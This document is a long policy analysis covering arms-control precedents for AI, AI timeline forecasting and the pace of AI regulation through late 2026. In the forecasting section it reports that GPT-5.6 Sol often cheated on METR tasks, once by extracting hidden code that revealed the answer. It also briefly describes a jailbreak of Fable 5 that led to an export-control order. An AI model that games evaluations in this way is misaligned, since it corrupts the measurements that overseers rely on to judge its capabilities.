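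The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that the treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines to 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number. Navies turned to large cruisers, according to Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington*. Governments tried and failed to limit the smaller ships in 1927, then succeeded in 1930. Japan, which had long resented its assigned tonnage ratio, let the treaties expire in 1936. Still, the limits had lasted 14 years, a respectable result for the period.

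SALT I had a similar gap. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The two countries stopped adding launchers and put more warheads on the missiles they had.

A cap on training compute could have the same effect if developers put more effort into inference or better algorithms. The cap might be harder to correct than the naval treaty was, because a government can't count a rival's unpublished algorithms the way it could count cruisers.

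### Late agreements that worked

Armies fired 66 million gas shells in the First World War, and gas killed an estimated 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol banned its use in 1925. All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began but hardly used them against enemies who could retaliate in kind.

Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped but was not the main reason. In 1915, commanders desperate to break a stalemate didn't know whether gas would win the war. By 1939, commanders knew it wouldn't, and that using it would bring retaliation. A ban can therefore be easier before anyone has tried a weapon or after it has disappointed its users. The hardest time may be in between, when armies still hope the weapon will be decisive.

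The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further: it banned production and stockpiling and required inspections. By 2022 its members had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared, but there have been serious violations, notably in Syria. Governments learned how little military value gas had only by using it for most of World War I. That would be a terrible way to learn about a weapon that could do much more damage.

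In 1987 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to ban ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which both had already deployed. The agreement took seven years to negotiate and lasted until 2019. Because the two countries acted late, they had to ban missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, since a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

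Potter made a related argument about MIRVs in 1977. He called it a myth that the time for a verifiable ban had passed, and argued that banning them on land-based missiles was still practical.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Scharre and Lamberth expect arms control to work when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, the rule is simple, few countries have to agree, and each can tell whether the others are complying. They think a ban on all military AI would be as unrealistic as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the late 19th century, but that limits on particular military uses may be possible, because governments did ban particular industrial weapons without restricting civilian chemistry or engines. That precedent is less encouraging for a treaty on training general-purpose models, which would restrict the civilian technology itself.

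*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers this overlap between economic and military AI the most important barrier to an agreement. It also notes that governments banned the use of gas ten years after the first large attack, and agreed on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after Hiroshima. The paper conjectures that they will probably have less time if they have to control a dangerous AI capability before anyone deploys it.

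AI also spreads faster than missile technology did. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs about six years after the first American test, while open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Developers can copy a model at almost no cost, and a military could change its software as soon as inspectors left. AI also has no close equivalent of the missile flight test. The governments negotiating over missiles controlled their own programmes, but private companies test AI models inside data centres, where even their own governments may not see the results.

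Researchers disagree about how much to take from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument against leaving AI safety work until just before powerful systems arrive. Because secrets leaked from the wartime bomb project despite tight security, he argues, a leading AI developer would probably have rivals close behind and little time to spare. The review also discusses the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. One lesson researchers draw is that rivals won't consider an agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet rejection of a freeze in 1964 is consistent with this.

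*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws more readily on nuclear policy as a template, but argues that humanity can't yet carry out AI arms control safely. The template also has its own problems, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

Six cases chosen for their timing can't establish a rule, especially when they also differ in the value of the weapon, the number of countries involved and the clarity of the agreement. There isn't a large sample to use instead. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War. Nobody knows whether a MIRV test ban would have lasted. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision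 of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon could have persuaded both the Pentagon and Moscow to accept a ban.

Governments can prepare for an agreement before they know when they will need it. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers went through quickly, partly because a 1980 convention was designed to take new protocols and governments had already called a conference on it to discuss landmines. Scharre and Lamberth also find that agreements tend to build on earlier ones, and they recommend starting with talks and small steps, which take patience. By their count, the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, and much of what they agreed to didn't survive the next war.

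## How are forecasts used to time intervention, and how reliable are they?

To prepare for a capability before it arrives, a government needs some idea of when it will arrive. Forecasts of AI progress inform at least four decisions, which don't all need the same kind of forecast.

Legislators use forecasts of how many models will exceed $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP to estimate what a threshold written years ahead will cover when it applies. Officials also need forecasts to decide when to start preparations with a long lead time, and a forecast that is off by a year shifts the start date by a year. To estimate how long a measure will stay effective, they need a rate instead of a date, such as how much the compute needed to match an existing model falls each year.

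Forecasters can also compare policies by how long each would delay a capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this for ways of funding safety research. Gan assumes that a company takes 18 months to get from automating its coding to building AI that beats top experts, and that the speed of research grows with the square root of the compute it uses. By Gan's equations, halving the share of compute used to make models more capable would stretch the 18 months to about 22. This delay of roughly four months is the same whether the period starts in 2027 or 2035, so such comparisons can be useful even when nobody can predict when the period will start.

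### Extrapolating a trend

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that a past trend will continue. The trend that AI forecasters use most is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

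$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log H - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. $H$ is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, $H$ was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work alone for two hours, or do whatever an employee does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. GPT-5 also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

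The horizon has grown quickly. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have reached a horizon of about one working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days). In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, or 165 days with its older set of tasks.

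To extrapolate from a horizon $h$ to a larger one $H$, a forecaster multiplies the doubling time $d$ by the number of doublings:

$$t = d \,\log_2(H/h)$$

Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave three doubling times that a forecaster could have used when GPT-5 came out in August 2025: 210 days for the historical trend, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The table extrapolates GPT-5's horizon at each of these rates and at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found later.

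| Doubling time | One work week (40 hours) | One work month (167 hours) | One work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | December 2027 | February 2029 | March 2031 |
| 185 days | September 2027 | September 2028 | July 2030 |
| 135 days | February 2027 | November 2027 | March 2029 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 | June 2027 | July 2028 |

Shortening the doubling time from 185 to 135 days brings the one-year horizon forward by 16 months. The top and bottom rows differ by more than two and a half years. A government that needed two years to prepare for AI that can do month-long tasks would have had to start by February 2027 under the slowest trend, but two months before GPT-5 came out under the fastest.

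Extrapolation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted past data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but a good fit to past data doesn't rule out a later change in the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributed the recent tenfold yearly growth to rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

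The measurements have become less reliable. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval, 5 to 40) if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The scoring choice therefore changed the estimate by at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the current pace.

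### Modelling the causes

A structural model represents what drives progress, so in principle it can predict when a trend will change. The most detailed one is the AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It describes how AI might take over AI research in three stages.

In the model's first stage, AI takes over coding. For each level of effective compute, the model estimates what share of coding tasks AI can do, and adds AI's work to that of human programmers. The added labour speeds up research, which makes algorithms more efficient and so raises effective compute. AI can then do more of the coding. The stage ends with the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

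In the model's next stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This leads to the "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. After that, AI improves AI with little human help until it beats top experts at virtually every task. The pace depends on how much compute the company has and how quickly good ideas run out. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also added to the model the time needed to train a new AI before an improvement takes effect, which made very fast jumps less likely.

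The forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values and read probabilities off the results. The hardest value to set is how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally inferred it from METR's time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. They now put more weight on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version needs only three numbers:

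$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift $U_0$ of 2, a required uplift $U_{AC}$ of 20 and a doubling time $d$ of five months. On these estimates, the required uplift would be reached in 21 months, around May 2028. But estimates of current uplift vary widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, and Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4. With the other estimates unchanged, a current uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027.

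METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the full model's sensitivity to one of its 33 parameters, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, so it is easier to check but omits more real-world factors.

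Revisions to the model's inputs have moved real forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Together with some other changes, this moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

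### Asking experts

Surveys don't require agreement on a model, but they rely on respondents knowing something useful about the future, and the wording of a question can matter as much as what they know. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022.

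### How past forecasts turned out

A good forecasting record on other subjects evidently didn't help much with AI in a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

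Simple extrapolation was more accurate but also underestimated the pace of progress. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at MIT, assumed that time horizons double every seven months and predicted that they would reach a full day's work in early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to the corrected figure in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Time horizons also reached a work week earlier than any of the three rates from August 2025 implied.

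Other expectations were too fast. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by mid-2025, several times what GPT-5 managed.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, has errors in both directions. It describes AI taking over AI research in 2027, which its authors didn't present as their central forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten, says Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 and suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

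The authors graded the scenario in August 2026 and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. They had correctly predicted that coding automation would dominate early 2026, and were about right that Chinese models would be some six months behind. But they had also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. AI was also speeding up research much less than they had predicted. The grades are the authors' own and depend on which measures they average.

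Three months later, the speed-up of research looked very different. After METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

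Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They suspect their model was wrong but haven't worked out why. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the model's error was much smaller.

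Lifland's experience shows how hard it is to correct for a model's flaws. An earlier version of the model gave December 2028 as the date for superhuman coding, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

These cases are too few to establish a general bias, but they suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tasks with checkable answers and to overestimate how fast governments and the public would react.

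### The spread of views in late 2026

Forecasts still differ by more than a decade. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

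Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews many of these people on a podcast, changed position sharply during 2026. In 2025, Patel gave a 60% chance of human-level general AI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Patel (2026) estimates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

Patel was persuaded largely by AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from winning an Olympiad gold medal in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Critics reply that AI still proves other people's conjectures and rarely asks important new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, because developers mainly want methods that measurably work and don't need a deep theory of why they work.

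Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50% in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's dates have probably moved closer, since a 2025 podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The argument there was that the Industrial Revolution required changes in farming, law, finance and transport as well as extra horsepower, and that smart AI would likewise be only one part of an economic transformation.

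The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. AI could take over research at one company years before it automates the whole economy, so Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 aren't estimates of the same event. But their probabilities for an intelligence explosion show that they also disagree about the next two years.

The main dispute is whether skill at checkable tasks will carry over to judgement, and the latest tests give some support to people who expect a longer wait. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own everyday tasks,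 and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

More evidence may not bring forecasters into agreement soon. A reader of the August update by the AI Futures Project (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though they use the same model. One of the forecasters agreed and said they should discuss it more among themselves.

### Acting when forecasters disagree

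Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan in either case. A simple calculation shows why their disagreement may matter less than it seems. Let $p$ be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives before 2029, $E$ the cost of preparing too early and $L$ the cost of preparing too late. Starting now is worthwhile if the expected cost of being late is larger:

$$pL > (1-p)E \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{L}{E} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

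At Kokotajlo's 50%, acting early is justified if acting too late would be worse than acting too early. At Erdil's 20%, acting too late would have to be more than four times as bad. Both would therefore start on a measure such as tracking chips or hiring inspectors, if they think a catastrophe would be thousands of times as bad as an idle agency. They could reasonably disagree about a long halt to AI development, which would mean giving up a great deal if the danger turned out to be far away.

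Besides costing money, acting too early may produce a rule that fits today's systems but misses the ones that turn out to be dangerous. Officials who warn loudly about 2027 may also find it harder to get attention in 2030 if 2027 passes without incident. Mowshowitz therefore rejects both plans that need more time than the fastest forecasts allow and plans that have no fallback if progress is slower. The harm from acting too late is harder to reverse when it involves something people can copy, such as the weights of a dangerous model.

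### Dates or measurements

A legislature can write its forecast into a rule as a date, for instance by requiring licences from January 2029. Companies then know exactly when to comply, and nobody can manipulate the trigger. But if progress is faster than expected, the rule starts too late, and if it is slower, companies pay to comply before the rule is needed.

A trigger rule is agreed now but takes effect only when a stated condition is met, such as any model reaching a certain time horizon. This avoids guessing the date, but it still requires a forecast, because the trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare after the trigger. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 11-fold in those two years, so the trigger should be set at about an eleventh of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the trigger should be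 set at about a hundredth. People who expect slow progress will consider a trigger that low far too cautious.

Somebody also has to measure the condition that triggers a rule, reliably and on time. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, doesn't test every model, and has struggled to make tasks long enough for the best models. A trigger set at a time horizon of 100 hours would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol under one scoring rule but not the other.

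Company data don't fully solve this problem, as Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research shows. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly be above it. With a fixed cutoff, a difference that small can determine whether the company faces the consequences of crossing it, and the company itself supplies most of the data.

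### Forecasts from interested parties

Many influential forecasts come from people who want a particular policy. The post in which Lifland and colleagues moved their dates to 2027 also calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown. They admit that in August they may have chosen parameters that confirmed what they already believed. AI companies also have a stake in forecasts, since they may gain if investors expect rapid progress but lose if regulators conclude that their models have crossed a threshold. METR took no payment for its assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate that moved many forecasts.

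Readers can partly check the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because the group grades its predictions and publishes its model, so critics can test the effect of changing a parameter. Agreement between its methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the November estimates rely on data from Anthropic and would all be wrong if those data were misleading. The forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government shouldn't mistake them for predictions of what will happen if it intervenes.

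But a government can't avoid the problem by ignoring forecasts. If it needs three years to prepare and decides in December 2026 not to begin, it is betting that it won't need to be ready before the end of 2029. Even Erdil, who expects full automation to take until about 2040, gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before then. Officials who make this bet by default rarely have to publish it, so nobody grades it afterwards, whereas the forecasts in *AI 2027* were later graded by the people who made them.

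## How quickly have governments acted so far?

Governments have taken anywhere from a few hours to more than five years to put AI rules into effect, and the EU will take more than seven years for the last part of its AI Act. The table shows the time from the day a government published a proposal or signed an order to the day somebody had to comply. The last column shows how much frontier training compute grows in that time at Epoch AI's trend rate of fivefold a year.

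| Measure | Clock starts | Takes effect | Months | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order that removed two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | Same day | 0 | None |
| US executive order, reports on large training runs | October 2023 | January 2024 | 3 | 1.5-fold |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | 3 and 4 | 1.5- and 1.7-fold |
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1.7-fold |
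| Illinois's SB 315 (from signature) | July 2026 | January 2027 | 5 | 2-fold |
| EU amendment delaying parts of the AI Act | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 | 3-fold |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 5-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 19-fold |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 1,000-fold |
| EU AI Act, power to fine those models' developers | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 5,000-fold |
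| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 79 and 87 | 40,000- and 120,000-fold, if the trend lasts |

The comparison makes executive orders look faster than they are, because officials draft them in private and the time is counted only from the president's signature. President Biden signed his order 11 months after ChatGPT came out, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models as "long-anticipated". Still, including any plausible drafting time would not close a gap of several years.

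### The EU AI Act

The EU published the final text of the AI Act on July 12, 2024, according to EUR-Lex, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. The law entered into force that August but applies in stages. Its first eight bans took effect in February 2025, according to the Commission's *AI Act*, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025.

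OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model when the Commission made its proposal, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. By the time the model duties applied, xAI had released Grok 4, which took about 1,600 times as much compute to train, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch.

The rules for general-purpose models moved faster than the law as a whole. They first appeared in the Council's position of December 2022 and began to apply 32 months later, in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company just for refusing to hand over information. Models on sale before August 2025 have until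 August 2027 to comply.

The duties on high-risk uses, such as marking exams, are the slowest part. Companies originally had to comply by August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the date for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

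### Why the EU delayed, and what critics say

Legislators gave two main reasons in the amendment's preamble: the technical standards were late, and so were the national bodies that must supervise companies and check their systems. Standards turn general duties, such as managing risk, into steps a company can follow, and a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The legislators wrote that without standards, companies faced a heavier burden than expected.

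The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards supporting the law are late. In May 2023, more than a year before the law was final, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and were still working on the rest. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, which doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that standards do.

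The EU took 39 months to write its rules for high-risk AI and will take another 41 to 49 months to start applying them. Faster lawmaking would have shortened the total by less than half.

The EU changed the AI Act's dates much more quickly than it had set them. The European Commission published its proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), on November 19, 2025. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 and, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, intended to adopt it before the August deadline. Parliament approved the deal on June 16, as the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records, and the Council followed on June 29. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment entered into force on July 27. The duties it postponed would have applied six days later, so careful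 companies had already had to prepare for the original deadline.

The Commission had wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates only as the latest possible start. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed timeline instead. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), presents this as a source of legal certainty. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will start then even if the standards aren't ready.

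The same amendment shows that the EU can also add a rule quickly. During the negotiations, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment and a little over four months after its publication. It covers a narrow practice that hardly anyone defends, so it needed far less administrative setup than the high-risk duties.

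Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU's high-risk rules demand too much and that delaying them bought time without fixing them. The delay is part of a wider EU simplification drive, which includes about a dozen bills. Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the drive, and a common complaint was that an institution built to write laws is bad at undoing them (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). Digital-rights groups object that the drive goes too far.

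A rule about older systems gives the last group a good argument. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems stay exempt after the duties begin. This matters less if companies redesign their products often, and most AI products change often.

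The delay matters less for frontier AI because the new dates apply to high-risk uses and leave the duties on general-purpose models in place.

### American state laws

Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law on the safety of frontier models, so the most durable American requirements come from the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, after its introduction that February, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

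SB 1047 would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed regulation in California by about a year and left the state with a narrower law. It also gave legislators time to learn from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto. Senator Wiener added SB 53's main transparency duties in July 2025, a month after the final report came out, and the bill became law less than three months later.

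New York's legislature was quick too, but its law has been slow to take effect. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. The version the legislature passed would have taken effect 90 days after her signature. The changes delayed the start to January 1, 2027, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

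*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not start until 2028, almost four years after California's legislators first took up SB 1047, which would have required outside audits from 2026.

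Congress or the courts could still block these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't revoke a state law on his own, as he can revoke a predecessor's executive order.

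### Federal orders that didn't last

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on the largest training runs. The department did so by late January 2024, when other developers were still trying to match GPT-4. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation to put the reporting on a regular schedule, but never finalized it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. Grok 3, probably the first model trained with more compute than the order's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, came out a month later. The government had imposed the reporting duty before such a model existed, but cancelled it just before it would have been most useful.

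A rule on exports of AI chips and model weights lasted even less time. The Commerce Department published it on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

The new administration opposed AI regulation in principle but kept intervening in particular cases. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls this a "shadow AI policy", which shapes the industry through decisions about individual companies without setting out the rules.

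### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided creating a licensing system. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president couldn't have lawfully created one without a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invoked neither. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, liked the basic structure but thought it should have been mandatory.

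On June 12, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

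Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak it reviewed amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost no new models, because no known safeguard stops all such jailbreaks.

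Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, and the government may have known things that it didn't tell the company, so outsiders have little evidence for deciding who was right. The order lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reviewed its concerns and lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the company said it would begin restoring access the next day.

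### From a voluntary framework to de facto licensing

On June 26, while the two Anthropic models were still offline, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration, and that OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". RANE warns that limits like these could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals.

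The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that the voluntary order created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Anthropic case doesn't quite show that, because the government relied on export controls, not the framework. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from the same government.

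The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) also described the result as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare. Conner noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to allies because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release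 Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

A second set of promises does have public deadlines. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

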